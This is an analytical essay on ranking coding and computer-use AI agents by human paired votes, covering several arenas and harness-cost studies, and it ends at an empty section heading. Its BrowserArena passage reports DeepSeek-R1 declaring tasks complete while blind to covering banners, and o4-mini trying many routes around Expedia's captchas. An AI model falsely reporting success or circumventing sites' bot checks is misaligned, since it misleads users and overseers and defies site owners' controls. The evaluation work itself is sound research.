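Voters on Copilot Arena know more about the task than most people who judge AI output. They wrote the surrounding code, or at least have it open, and know what the next lines should do. They also have a reason to choose carefully, because the winning completion goes straight into their file. But they usually decide within seconds and without running the code. A voter might accept a completion for a random-number function, discover ten minutes later that it never returns the highest number, and rewrite it, but the original vote still counts.

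An ordinary completion tool shows one suggestion at a time, so it can't collect votes between suggestions. It can record whether the user accepts a suggestion and check later whether the accepted code is still in the file, a measure Chi and colleagues call code persistence.

| Measure | What the tool records | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | The user accepts one of two completions | Position on the screen; faults that appear only when the code runs |
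| Acceptance | The user accepts a single completion | Easy tasks and users who accept almost everything |
| Survival | Accepted code remains in the file after a set time | Faulty code that nobody checks; good code that a change of plan makes unnecessary |

Votes have an advantage over acceptance rates because both models in a battle complete the same code. If one model serves beginners writing short scripts and another serves engineers working on a large program, the first may have a higher acceptance rate only because its tasks are easier.

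Copilot Arena's ranking leaves out cases where the user accepts neither completion, while acceptance rates include them. If both models fail on a difficult piece of code, the user keeps typing and neither score changes, so the ranking depends mostly on code for which at least one model wrote something acceptable.

Those cases may be a small minority. The 11,604 votes amount to about one for every 390 suggestions, and the scale on the researchers' chart of acceptance rates ends at 0.7%. In a November 2024 post, however, LMArena reported more than 10,000 battles from 100,000 completions, or about one in ten. The two figures may be based on different definitions of a completion. For example, only one may include completions that users never saw because they had kept typing.

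Survival comes closest to what a programmer wants from a completion, since it reflects later testing and second thoughts. It is also harder to measure, because the tool has to keep monitoring the file after the vote, which intrudes more on users' privacy, and someone has to decide how much users can edit a completion before it no longer counts as having survived.

A ranking based on how much accepted code users keep could differ from one based on votes. When Chi and colleagues added length to their ranking model, longer completions had a clear advantage, though the main groups in the ranking stayed the same. A user might accept fifteen lines because the first ten are useful, then delete the rest. The longer completion would win the vote, but a shorter one might have a larger share of its code left an hour later. Chi and colleagues see some value in letting users accept imperfect code, because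 they can vote for a completion that is slightly wrong but still useful, which an automatic test would fail.

The team planned to add a persistence measure in November 2024, and the paper still lists it as future work. Without it, the number of winning completions that stayed in users' files is unknown.

### Editing on request, and the extension after 2025

Copilot Arena also let users ask for changes to existing code. The user highlighted some lines and typed an instruction, and the extension showed two proposed edits side by side, marking what each would add and remove. Chi, Chen and colleagues analysed about 3,000 votes on six models in *Code Editing in Copilot Arena*. The median instruction was 34 characters long. One user wrote "fix the syntax please" and another "make this code beautiful", so the models had to work out most of the user's intention from the highlighted code.

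Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for edits with 1058 points, ahead of GPT-4o with 1024. GPT-4o mini had come last for completions, 62 points behind Llama 3.1 405B, but it came third for edits, 18 points ahead of Llama. The published margins for the edit scores, about 14 points, are too narrow, since three thousand votes on six models should give margins of about 21 points. Even so, GPT-4o mini's 80-point gain relative to Llama is too large to be due to chance. It is further evidence that GPT-4o mini ranked low for completions partly because it had trouble filling gaps, which the editing mode did not require.

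Users also tended to prefer the models that wrote shorter edits, the opposite of the pattern for completions. The researchers caution that the better models may just have happened to write shorter edits. The edits later supplied the tasks for the EDIT-Bench benchmark.

By April 2025 the extension had about 500 daily users and more than 3,000 users in total, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real-World LLM Coding Abilities*. Mistral and the startup Inception each tested a coding model on the extension before release. Inception wanted to show that its Mercury Coder was both fast and good, but the ranking could only support the claim about quality.

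The leaderboard of 29 May 2025 had 32,101 votes on 14 models. None of those models was newer than early 2025, and the completions ranking is missing from Arena's 2026 list of leaderboards. The extension's code remained public, but in January 2026 the *copilot-arena* page on SourcePulse, an automatic tracker of open-source projects, showed no new bug reports or proposed changes in the previous 30 days.

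## Voting on programs that run

Copilot Arena's voters usually chose within seconds, without running the code. WebDev Arena, which opened in December 2024, turns a request into two web apps and lets users try both before voting. They can press the buttons and fill in the forms to find out which app does what they asked.

### A battle between two web apps

Suppose a user asks for a simple chess game. As Arena describes the process, the battle has five steps:

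1. The platform adds its standing instructions to the request and sends the text to two anonymous models.
2. Each model fills in a form with fixed fields, including its plan, the extra software packages the app needs, the command that installs them, and the code.
3. The platform installs the packages and starts each app in its own sandbox, a small virtual machine with its own processor time, memory and network connection.
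4. The user plays both games.
5. She votes for one app, a tie or "both bad".

A sandbox starts in about 150 milliseconds, so it adds little to the wait.

The standing instructions tell each model it is an expert React engineer and designer, and promise it a $1 million tip for good work. They require TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that checks for mismatched data types, and Tailwind, a library of ready-made styles. All the code must be in one file. These rules explain why Simon Willison got React apps when he asked for plain HTML.

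The same instructions call for good spacing and a consistent colour palette, so some of the good design that voters credit to a model comes from the platform. Fixed tools make the apps easier to run and compare, but exclude other popular frameworks such as Vue and Svelte, and server frameworks such as Django and Rails. Arena also acknowledges that real projects normally have many files.

Arena tested several models both with and without the requirement to fill in the form, and every model scored higher when it could answer freely. The gains ranged from about 13 points to 89 points, the largest for a Gemini model. An 89-point lead means that voters would prefer the version that answered freely in about 62% of battles.

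### Requests, ties and broken apps

Website design accounted for 15.3% of requests, games for 12.1%, and copies of existing sites and apps for 11.6%. The rest fell into eight other categories. Models' strengths varied both between and within categories. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked near the bottom for games but much higher elsewhere, and DeepSeek R1 did better on job boards than on portfolio sites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet led the overall ranking, with an average win rate of 76%.

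Many users chose a sample prompt from the front page instead of writing their own. Arena gives the vote total as over 80,000, but as 103,096 in its analysis of these repeated prompts. Removing the repeats cut the larger total by 40%, to 61,473, whereas the same kind of filter later removed around 10% of votes on the main platform. The ranking hardly changed, apart from a few minor swaps involving models such as DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o. However, the votes covered a narrower range of tasks than the same number of original prompts would have.

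About 26% of WebDev Arena's votes were ties of some kind, compared with 35% on Chatbot Arena. Most of these were "both bad" votes, which made up 18% of all votes and left about 8% for ordinary ties. Arena concludes that web apps are much easier to tell apart than chat replies. That is probably true, but some of the easy choices must have been between an app that worked and one that didn't.

Some apps failed because the model used a package that did not exist or that it had not imported, or because it wrote code that would not compile. Llama 3.1 made these errors most often. Other apps started but mishandled their state. A chess game, for example, might lose track of whose turn it was. Models on WebDev Arena wrote each app in a single attempt, so they could not correct such errors before the user saw the result.

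A broken app should lose, because nobody can use it. But a loss over one missing package, which may take a minute to fix, counts as much as a loss over a badly designed app. Some failures also depended on the platform's rules. Arena lists TypeScript compilation errors among the common causes of "both bad" votes, and a model writing plain JavaScript could not have made them. Arena said it needed a more detailed way to classify errors.

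### From one file to a project

In November 2025 Arena replaced WebDev Arena with Code Arena, where models work as agents. Arena gives the models tools such as `create_file`, `read_file` and `edit_file`, and one for running commands. To build a bill-splitting page, a model might create one file for the layout and another for the calculation, read them back, and edit the one with a mistake. The user can then ask for a tip field, and both models revise their projects.

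The first projects on Code Arena consisted of HTML, CSS and JavaScript files, so users could get the plain web page Willison had wanted. Apps made of several React files came later and have had their own category in the ranking since February 2026.

Arena saves each session, so users can return to an app or share it through a link. It also logs the models' actions and stores each vote with the model version, response time and environment. Arena claims that this makes every result reproducible, but "traceable" would be more accurate. The log can show which two apps a voter saw. If someone sent the same request again, the models might write different apps, and another voter might choose the other model.

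Users can also watch and explore an app while the model is still building it. If one app is usable before the other is finished, they may favour the faster model. Arena says it audits interface changes for effects on voting and compensates for those effects before updating the leaderboard.

Arena started a new leaderboard without any votes from WebDev Arena because those votes came from a different environment and scoring system. It kept the old ranking online for a time as WebDev Legacy. Readers can therefore infer little about a model's score on one leaderboard from its score on the other.

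On 24 February 2026 the HTML category had 123,082 votes on 46 models, according to Arena. Its four highest-scoring models had between 222 and 419 votes each, and the leader's rank spread was 1 to 4. The whole WebDev leaderboard, which also covers React apps, had more than three times as many votes by 19 June.

### Full-stack apps

On 28 July 2026 Arena added a separate ranking for full-stack apps. Much of a simple web app runs in the user's browser, but a full-stack app also has code on a server, which typically saves data in a database and checks users' logins. The developer has to deploy the app by installing it on a server that other people can reach. Arena describes the tasks in this ranking as multi-step reasoning, tool use and "end-to-end app generation".

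Voters can test more when an app has a working server. With a full-stack bill splitter, for example, they could create an account, save a bill, log out, and log back in to check that the bill is still there. An app with a convincing login form but no database would fail this test, though it might win the vote of someone who only looked at the first screen. Thorough testing takes longer, however, and more of the code runs where voters can't see it.

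### BigCodeArena and programs in other languages

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, extended this kind of voting beyond web apps. Their platform opened in February 2025 with ten models. It supports ten languages: Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, HTML, C, C++, Java, Go, Rust and Markdown. Programs run in one of eight environments:

- React, Vue and Core Web, for web pages and web apps.
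- Streamlit and Gradio, for interactive apps written in Python.
- PyGame, for games.
- Mermaid, for diagrams.
- Interpreter, for programs such as algorithms that print a result.

The platform shows neither result until both programs have finished running, so that users don't favour the faster model. Users can edit the code and run it again, which helps them tell whether a fault is trivial or serious. They can then vote for one side, a tie or "both bad", and the ranking treats the last two the same way.

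New models need votes quickly, so BigCodeArena gives them more battles. Each model i has a weight wi, and the chance of drawing models i and j together is:

p(i, j) = wi × wj / Σ wk × wl

The sum runs over all pairs. If ten established models have a weight of 1 and a newcomer has a weight of 2, the newcomer takes part in about 31% of battles. With equal weights, it would take part in 18%.

The platform recorded 14,123 conversations in five months. Zhuo and colleagues based their ranking on 4,731 votes because they kept only conversations with at least two turns in which code had run. The conversations came from just over 500 internet addresses, or about 28 per address. The researchers had also recruited 15 volunteer experts and asked them to use varied prompts. A small number of active people may therefore have had a large influence on the ranking.

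Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o1-mini, ranked highest, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The order stayed much the same when the researchers compared only programs in the same environment or the same language. But on WebDev Arena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ranked second, ahead of o3-mini. The two platforms had different tasks, instructions and voters, and any of these differences could explain why the order changed.

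Zhuo and colleagues also compared models by programming language. The two leading models won most often in common languages such as Python, Java and C++, but Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest win rate in Rust. These comparisons required only three conversations per model, so the results for rarer languages may mean little.

The researchers argue that people can't judge code reliably without running it. In their main example, two models each write code for an image gallery. Both look reasonable as code, but only one produces a working, attractive gallery. The researchers also cite earlier studies in which people who had only read code misjudged whether it was correct.

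A direct test of whether running programs changes people's votes would show the same pairs of programs to two groups, one that only reads the code and one that also runs it. Zhuo and colleagues made this comparison with 15 AI judges, and 13 of them agreed with the human votes more often when they had the programs' output as well as the code. The human voters had also seen the programs run, so the output probably influenced their choices, but it is unclear how many would have voted differently after reading only the code.

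### How much the harness matters

An agent's rank depends on its harness as well as its model, and some Code Arena entries name both. Arena added three OpenAI models with the label "codex-harness" in March 2026, and others in May and July. The model gpt-5.6-sol-xhigh has appeared with that label since 10 July and without it since 31 July. If both entries faced similar requests, the harness would explain any gap between their scores, but a gap between the labelled entry and another company's model could come from either the model or the harness.

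Researchers from Arena and Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab measured the effect of the harness on coding tasks with automatic tests. Arena published the study, *HarnessTax*, on 16 September 2026. A Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), gives the design:

- Seven models: four of Anthropic's Claude models (Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol and Luna), and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI.
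- Three harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Pi, which belongs to neither company.
- Sixty tasks: 30 from SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real bugs that a programmer can fix in one file, and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a command line.
- Three attempts at each task, with a limit of 100 turns per attempt.

Each of the 21 combinations made 90 attempts on each benchmark. The researchers calculated costs from the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) and the prices on 1 September 2026, so that subscriptions and discounts would not affect the comparison. They blocked internet access during the SWE-bench tasks so that agents could not look up the answers.

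Changing the harness barely affected a model's success rate, but the cost of achieving the same quality varied up to fivefold. With only 30 tasks per benchmark, the study could have missed modest differences in success.

Four other studies that ran the same models in different harnesses support the result: *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* and *ShellBench* (2026). All of them used coding tasks except *ShellBench*, which used everyday tasks.

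| Study | Models | Difference in success | Difference in cost or tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HarnessTax* | 7 | Hardly any | Cost up to 5 times as high |
| Liu and Han | 7 | At most 2 to 5 points where the data set a limit, but 14 for one pairing | Cost from under 10% higher to 3 or 4 times as high |
| Arjmandi | 2 | About 1 point | Cost per solved task 1.2 to 1.6 times as high |
| *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* | 2 | 0 to 8 points | Up to 40 times the tokens per solved task |
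| *ShellBench* | 11 | Small | 2.6 times the input tokens in Claude Code as in Pi |

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, even if nothing has changed. As a control, Liu and Han therefore ran each model again in the same harness and found that a rerun changed about as many outcomes as a new harness did. Without reruns, ordinary variation could easily be mistaken for an effect of the harness.

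Some pairings of model and harness did matter. The harness OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. Arjmandi also found that, with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's own harness did 9 points worse than a neutral one on tasks from software projects but nearly 24 points better on contest problems. He divided the tasks into these groups after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a fresh test. Neither of the two models in his study had a clear overall advantage in its maker's harness, although companies often tune a harness to their own models.

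The large differences in cost come partly from text that the harness sends repeatedly. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) compared Claude Code with Pi on the same models and tasks. Claude Code's fixed opening text was 12 to 15 times as long as Pi's, and Claude Code took 2 to 7 times as many turns. These effects multiply, so if the text is 12 times as long and the agent takes twice as many turns, the model has to process 24 times as much opening text. Claude Code's cost per success was 5 to 30 times as high as Pi's, while their success rates were similar.

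The cost ratios in these studies vary widely, partly because some studies compare tokens and others compare money, and providers often charge less for text they have recently processed. Missing usage records can also affect the ratios. In Arjmandi's study, 58 runs on the Anthropic account have no usage records. Depending on which harness those runs belonged to, the neutral harness could have cost from 0.7 to 2.3 times as much as Anthropic's.

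*How good is your harness?* reached a different conclusion about success. It used a statistical method to divide the variation in agents' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between models and harnesses, and found that choosing the best harness helped about as much as choosing the best model. This may be because the harnesses it covered varied more in quality than the mature products in *HarnessTax*. If so, developers gain a lot by avoiding a poor harness but little by switching between good ones.

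None of these experiments measured votes. A harness might leave the pass rate unchanged but produce better-looking apps, for example because its instructions specify a consistent palette. In Arena's own test of the form in WebDev Arena, the same model gained up to 89 points, so the software around a model can greatly affect votes. Automatic test results are therefore not enough to show that the harness has little effect on Code Arena's ranking.

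Voters also don't pay for the tokens, so an agent that spends five times as much as its rival to build an equally good app has the same chance of winning. Voters may notice a delay, though. In *ShellBench*, the median run took 1.31 minutes in Pi, the fastest harness, and 2.86 minutes in OpenClaw, the slowest.

### What a few minutes of use leave unseen

In a few minutes, a user can see how an app looks, whether it starts and whether its main functions work. Arena gives three criteria for judging apps on Code Arena, and they cover much the same ground:

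- Functionality: whether the app does what it should.
- Usability: whether it is clear, responsive and easy to use.
- Fidelity: whether it matches the request.

Voters also consider design and taste, and each vote combines everything into one choice, so a beautiful app with one broken button can beat a plain app that works.

The criteria do not include security. Suppose two bill splitters look and behave alike, but one stores each bill at a web address ending in a number and lets anyone see other people's bills by changing that number. A voter who looks only at her own bill would not notice the flaw. The sandbox does not prevent this, because it protects the rest of the platform from the app, not the app's users from one another. Arena does not describe any security tests of winning apps in its descriptions of WebDev Arena and Code Arena.

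Maintainability, or how easily programmers can change a program later, is hard to judge without reading the code. Code Arena lets voters inspect every file, but a tidy project and a tangled one can look the same in the preview. BigCodeArena lets voters give optional, separate opinions on correctness, efficiency, maintainability and design, though Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that some of these qualities are hard to quantify. WebDev Arena could reveal even less about maintainability, because its models had to put everything in one file and never had to decide how to divide a program into parts.

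A trial by one person also doesn't show how an app behaves when many people use it at once. If each request takes 50 milliseconds of processor time, the app will feel fast to a single visitor, but one processor can handle only 20 such requests a second. At 100 requests a second, a queue builds up and the app soon becomes unusable. A version that takes 5 milliseconds per request could handle that traffic, but a voter trying the two side by side would hardly notice the difference.

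To study these hidden qualities, researchers with access to Code Arena's saved projects could run security scans and load tests on both apps from each battle, then check how often voters had chosen the app that did better.

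## Voting on agents that browse the web and operate a computer

Voters on Code Arena judge apps that run inside the platform's own sandbox, but an agent that looks up train times or compares hotel prices works on websites that other people own and change. Two university projects have tried paired voting on such agents. BrowserArena, from the University of Pennsylvania, compares agents that control a web browser. Computer Agent Arena, led by the University of Hong Kong, gives each agent a whole desktop with files and programs.

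### A battle on the live web

In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a platform they built on Chatbot Arena's public code. For each user's task, the platform draws two language models at random and gives each its own browser. One user, for example, asked for the last train of the day from Cardiff Central to Barry Docks. Both models run in the same harness, the open-source library Browser Use, so a difference in results should come from the models.

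At each step the harness sends the model the task, the earlier steps, the open tabs and a numbered list of the page's elements, such as links and buttons. Models that can process images also receive a screenshot with the numbers marked on it. The model replies with an assessment of its last step, notes on its progress, its next goal and the actions to take. For the train search, it might type "Cardiff Central" into box 14 and click button 17.

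When both agents have finished, the user sees their answers and an animation of each agent's steps, then votes for one agent or a tie. The researchers ignored "both bad" votes because they wanted to know which agent got further even when both failed.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a service that finds paid volunteers for studies. Participants had to set tasks that required using websites, such as comparing bus fares, rather than questions that a chatbot or search results could answer. The researchers approved 213 responses, but after outages, logging faults and invalid entries, only 109 tasks from 98 people remained, each with one vote.

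DeepSeek-R1 ranked first in a comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and o4-mini. This is surprising because R1 was the only model that could not process screenshots, but 109 votes are far too few to establish that it was the best of the five. Each model appeared in about 44 head-to-head comparisons, so its score has a margin of error of roughly 100 points either way. Two models' scores would have to differ by about 145 points, equivalent to a 70% win rate, to show clearly which was better.

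### Would other people have voted the same way?

To test how much votes depend on the voter, Anupam and colleagues collected 165 new judgments on 25 of the battles. The new majority agreed with the original vote in 63.2% of cases, and most of the disagreement was about ties. With ties removed, the majority agreed with every original vote, and agreement between individual voters rose from 57.6% to 83%. Voters mostly saw the same agent as better but differed on how large its lead had to be before they would not call a tie.

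The researchers also had two AI models judge the battles. GPT-4o matched the original vote 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79% when it was given only the traces. With only the animations it fell to 48%, although its reported confidence was higher.

The figures don't clearly show the sizable gap between AI judges and people that the researchers report. With ties included, GPT-4o agreed with the original votes slightly more often than the new human majority did. A fair comparison would remove the ties for both. The sample is also tiny. 63.2% can't be a share of 25 battles, but it matches 12 out of 19. If the comparison covered 19 battles, each one changed the result by about five percentage points.

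### Marking each step

A vote shows which agent did better but not where the other went wrong, so the researchers also asked each participant to mark every step in both traces as correct or incorrect and explain the incorrect ones. For example, if an agent's goal was to close a cookie notice and the notice stayed on the screen, the participant would mark that step as incorrect. These labels could also help train agents. One weakness is that the agent sets the goal of each step, so a step can count as correct even if its goal was pointless.

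The researchers used language models to describe 218 annotated examples and group the descriptions. From the groups they picked three recurring problems for further tests: captchas (puzzles meant to keep automated programs out), pop-up banners, and going straight to a web address instead of searching first. These were not simply the most frequent problems. In one version of the grouping, repeated parsing errors, in which software fails to interpret text, appeared in 54 examples and failures with cookie notices in 12.

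To study captchas, the researchers wrote or generated 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which reliably blocked their agents. Some agents kept looking for another way to reach the site, and o4-mini tried the widest range of methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet more often gave up on Expedia, going to a different site in 60% of the tasks. The researchers suggest that o4-mini is better at getting around captchas, but they counted the methods it tried rather than the tasks it completed. They also used o4-mini to identify the methods in the traces.

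To study pop-ups, they generated 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which shows visitors a privacy notice. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published.

| Model | Noticed the banner | Closed it | Marked the task as complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 | 6 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 14 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 73 | 13 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

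R1 never detected a banner, yet it marked more than half of its tasks as complete. The researchers write that R1 consistently misleads users about closing banners, which goes further than their test supports. They recorded whether an agent reported finishing a task but didn't check whether it had. R1 works from the page's text, so it may have read some headlines correctly even though a banner covered them on the screen, and some of its 43 reports of completion may be true.

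The pattern is still worrying for a platform that depends on votes, because an agent can't warn voters about obstacles it can't see. R1's readiness to declare success may have helped it reach first place, though there are too few votes to test this.

The test of direct navigation hardly reproduced the problem. The researchers gave each model 100 trivia questions. In 428 of the 500 runs the agent searched Google, in nine it answered at once, and in one it went straight to Wikipedia. The other 62 runs failed, 50 of them with Gemini. In the users' tasks, agents had tried to open an address directly in 77 of the 218 examples. Trivia questions don't name a website, so the agents had less reason to guess an address.

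### Two desktops that start alike

Computer Agent Arena covers work that a browser alone can't do, such as editing a document or changing a computer's settings. A user chooses Windows or Ubuntu Linux, then one of more than 600 prepared starting scenes with certain websites, programs and files. She can also upload a file, open a web page of her own or copy a code project from GitHub before she writes the task. One user asked the agents to put a password on a PDF contract and check it by reopening the file.

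The platform starts two cloud-hosted computers from the same disk image, with the same software versions, and runs the same setup script on both. It records these details so that researchers can later check that the two machines matched. The agents work at the same time, which reduces the chance that a website changes between their runs. The researchers also update the sample files every month and randomise file names to prevent agents from adapting too closely to the files.

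The agent receives a screenshot and replies with an action, such as a click or a line of typing. It can also declare the task done or impossible, or ask the user a question. It has to stop after 50 steps. The user can watch both desktops live and then sees the two recordings side by side, with clicks and keystrokes marked. The user votes for one agent, a tie or "both bad", and separately marks each result as correct, partially correct or wrong.

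In the PDF battle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set the password, saved and closed the file, and reopened it with the password. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent from ByteDance, kept typing the password into an inactive box. The user voted for Claude and marked UI-TARS's result as partially correct.

### Which votes count

The platform collected 3,418 votes, 1,773 from members of the public and 1,645 from paid participants on Prolific. *Computer Agent Arena* lists several reasons for removing votes:

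- The task was almost identical to an earlier one.
- The request had nothing to do with using a computer, such as a joke or a sum.
- The task needed an online account, a payment or a change to the system, such as a restart.
- The session had a technical fault, such as a damaged recording.
- The agent performed too badly. The platform retired any agent that users marked as correct in fewer than 10% of its first 100 votes.

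Three reviewers also checked about 600 sessions by hand. This left 2,201 votes on 12 agents, or 64% of the total.

According to the paper's appendix, paid participants cast 682 valid votes. If these belong to the same final set, about 41% of the paid votes and about 86% of the public ones were kept. The 237 public users would then have cast more than two-thirds of the votes in the ranking, averaging over six each, so the ranking depends on a smaller group than its total of 1,058 users suggests.

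The votes look fairly consistent. When three people independently labelled 100 of the recordings, their agreement was 0.72 for preferences and 0.78 for correctness, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

### The ranking beside OSWorld

The natural comparison is *OSWorld*, a static benchmark of 369 automatically checked computer tasks from the same research group in Hong Kong. The last column of the table gives success rates on its corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). These runs had the same 50-step limit as the arena, except for Qwen's, which had a 100-step limit.

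| Agent | Arena score | Battles | Marked correct by users | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% | 43.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% | 35.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% | – |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% | 31.3% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% | 56.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 1023 | 109 | 38.5% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 425 | 35.8% | – |
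| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% | – |
| o4-mini | 895 | 266 | 15.4% | – |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 895 | 504 | 15.9% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 432 | 8.6% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 377 | 11.8% | – |

The researchers describe "striking ranking reversals" between their arena and static benchmarks, but the only large one in this table is CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click. Among the six agents with scores on both OSWorld and the arena, it ranked first on OSWorld and fourth in the arena. The rank correlation for the six is 0.54, or 0.90 without CoAct-1. Operator and OpenCUA also change places, but this could be chance, because they are only 41 points apart in the arena and OpenCUA has only 109 battles.

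CoAct-1's fall is probably real. Its score has a margin of error of about 65 points, but it trails Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 97 points and Claude Sonnet 4 by 124, and both gaps are larger than their uncertainty.

The researchers' own chart compares five agents and includes two web-task benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second of the five in the arena but third on OSWorld, and third of four on each web benchmark. The chart also places Operator above UI-TARS-1.5 in the arena, but UI-TARS is 28 points ahead in the main ranking.

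The researchers overstate how certain the ranking is. They write that the confidence intervals of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet don't overlap. With 416 and 507 battles, the two scores should have margins of error of about 33 and 30 points, and they are only 27 points apart, so the intervals should overlap. The researchers also say that they could reliably detect differences of 50 points, but they assume more than 200 votes for each pair of agents. Twelve agents make 66 pairs, so the average pair had about 33 votes.

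### Explaining the reversals

The researchers say the rankings differ because users set a wider range of tasks and because people judge how an agent works as well as its final result. The tasks are certainly different, as a language model that compared 1,000 of the users' tasks with OSWorld's found only 207 similar ones. Users wrote about 17 words on average and often left out details such as a file's location.

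When the researchers ranked the agents separately on the similar and the dissimilar tasks, UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the similar ones, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet led on both. They take this as evidence that static benchmarks reward agents for fitting a narrow set of tasks. But the change in order could easily be chance, because the seven agents in this comparison had only 207 battles among them, or about 60 each. That gives a margin of error of nearly 90 points, and all the scores lie within about 120 points of one another.

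The researchers say CoAct-1 ranked low because it often used code for tasks that needed only a few clicks, and when the code failed, nothing on the screen showed why. It was competitive on technical tasks, where code is useful. Its successful runs took only about three steps. Voters who watch a screen recording may also miss good work done in code, which may partly explain the low rank.

The low ranks of the general-purpose models may also have much to do with the harness, the software around the model, although the researchers say that their setup isolates the model. The platform uses a developer's own agent software where it exists, as for Operator and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a standard harness for other models, presumably including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Gemini came last in the arena. Yet in a different harness, Agent S2, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 45.8% of OSWorld-Verified within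 50 steps, according to Yutori, slightly more than the arena's leader did.

### What users rewarded and where agents failed

Agents that users marked as correct more often also won more often. When users marked both agents as correct, the winner took on average only about one fewer step and finished two seconds sooner, so speed seems to have mattered little. However, users voted and marked correctness on the same form, so someone who liked an agent may have marked its result more generously.

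Users also judged partially correct work. In one battle, two OpenAI models had to replace the word "challenges" with "difficulties" throughout a document and mark the changes in red. The user marked both results as partially correct but still preferred one. A benchmark that checks only the finished document would score both as failures.

Agents that asked the user one or two questions had the highest win rates, while those that asked none or many did worse. This is consistent with the tasks being vague, but it doesn't prove that asking questions wins votes. Claude Sonnet 4 and Operator were good at asking questions but may have won for other reasons. A better test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the ability to ask questions.

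The researchers also wanted to know whether an agent was good at everything or only at certain tasks. They calculated its rate of correct results for each type of task and combined the rates into a generalization score:

GenScore = H × max(0, 1 − σ/μ) × (m/μ)

Here μ is the average of the rates, σ their standard deviation, m the lowest rate, and H their harmonic mean, which low values pull down strongly. An agent that gets 50% right on each of two types of task scores 0.50, while one that gets 80% on the first and 20% on the second scores only 0.05, even though its average is the same.

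Across nine agents, this score correlated at 0.95 with the arena score. The researchers conclude that success in the arena depends on being good at many kinds of task. But agents that are correct more often also tend to have higher H, so the correlation may largely reflect the finding that correct agents win.

Apart from misplaced clicks and poor plans, the researchers describe three kinds of error that scripted tasks tend to miss:

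- Agents lost track of information in long or repetitive jobs, such as converting a series of files.
- Agents guessed at missing details when they should have asked.
- Agents understood the task but slipped on small actions, for example by adding text to a field when they should have replaced it.

Agents from 2024 and 2025 made these errors. The best of them in the table solved 56.4% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. According to Yutori, Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August 2026 with a limit of 100 steps. Newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes, or make them only in longer tasks.

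### Websites that change between runs

A static benchmark on live websites needs constant repair. XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, reports in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that about ten people spent two months working on some 300 reported problems with the benchmark. Sites had changed their layout or begun to block agents, and booking tasks had gone out of date. One task depended on a download that speedtest.net no longer offered.

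Paired votes avoid part of this problem because they need no stored answer. If a shop changes its prices overnight, both agents see the new prices and the user can still judge the agents. Both platforms run their agents in parallel, though a website may still show a captcha to only one of them. BrowserArena controls less of the starting conditions because it supplies only a browser, while Computer Agent Arena also gives both agents the same files and programs.

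Neither platform can repeat a battle exactly. Computer Agent Arena's records are enough to rebuild the two desktops, but not an airline's website as it was last month. An agent that joins the ranking later is also tested on a different web from its rivals. XLANG Lab has begun to replace some unstable sites with simulated pages. An arena could do the same, but it would lose some of the realism that is its main advantage over a benchmark.

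### The price of a vote

Computer Agent Arena estimates the cost of a battle at $1.24: $0.72 for the models, $0.50 for the voter and $0.02 for two cloud computers that run for about 15 minutes. At that rate, the 3,418 original votes would have cost about $4,200, or $1.93 for each vote kept after filtering. The estimate understates the cost of people's time, because many voters were unpaid and $0.50 covers only about four minutes at the study's rate of £6 an hour.

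BrowserArena paid its participants about $1,000 in total, or $9.17 for each of the 109 votes it kept. These payments also covered the step labels. The median participant in the largest batch took 35 minutes to set a task, wait for the agents, mark their steps and vote. People who only watched a finished battle and voted took 57 seconds on average, so most of the expense comes from what happens before the vote.

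These costs explain why both rankings are so uncertain. Computer Agent Arena would need about 28,000 votes to bring the margins for 12 agents down to 10 points, a typical margin on Arena's ranking of web apps. Those votes would cost more than $50,000 at $1.93 each, and each new agent would require more.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a successor to the benchmark with 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Few volunteers would sit through two attempts at such a task. Arena avoids this by ranking agents from single sessions.

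### Accounts, side effects and unwanted routes

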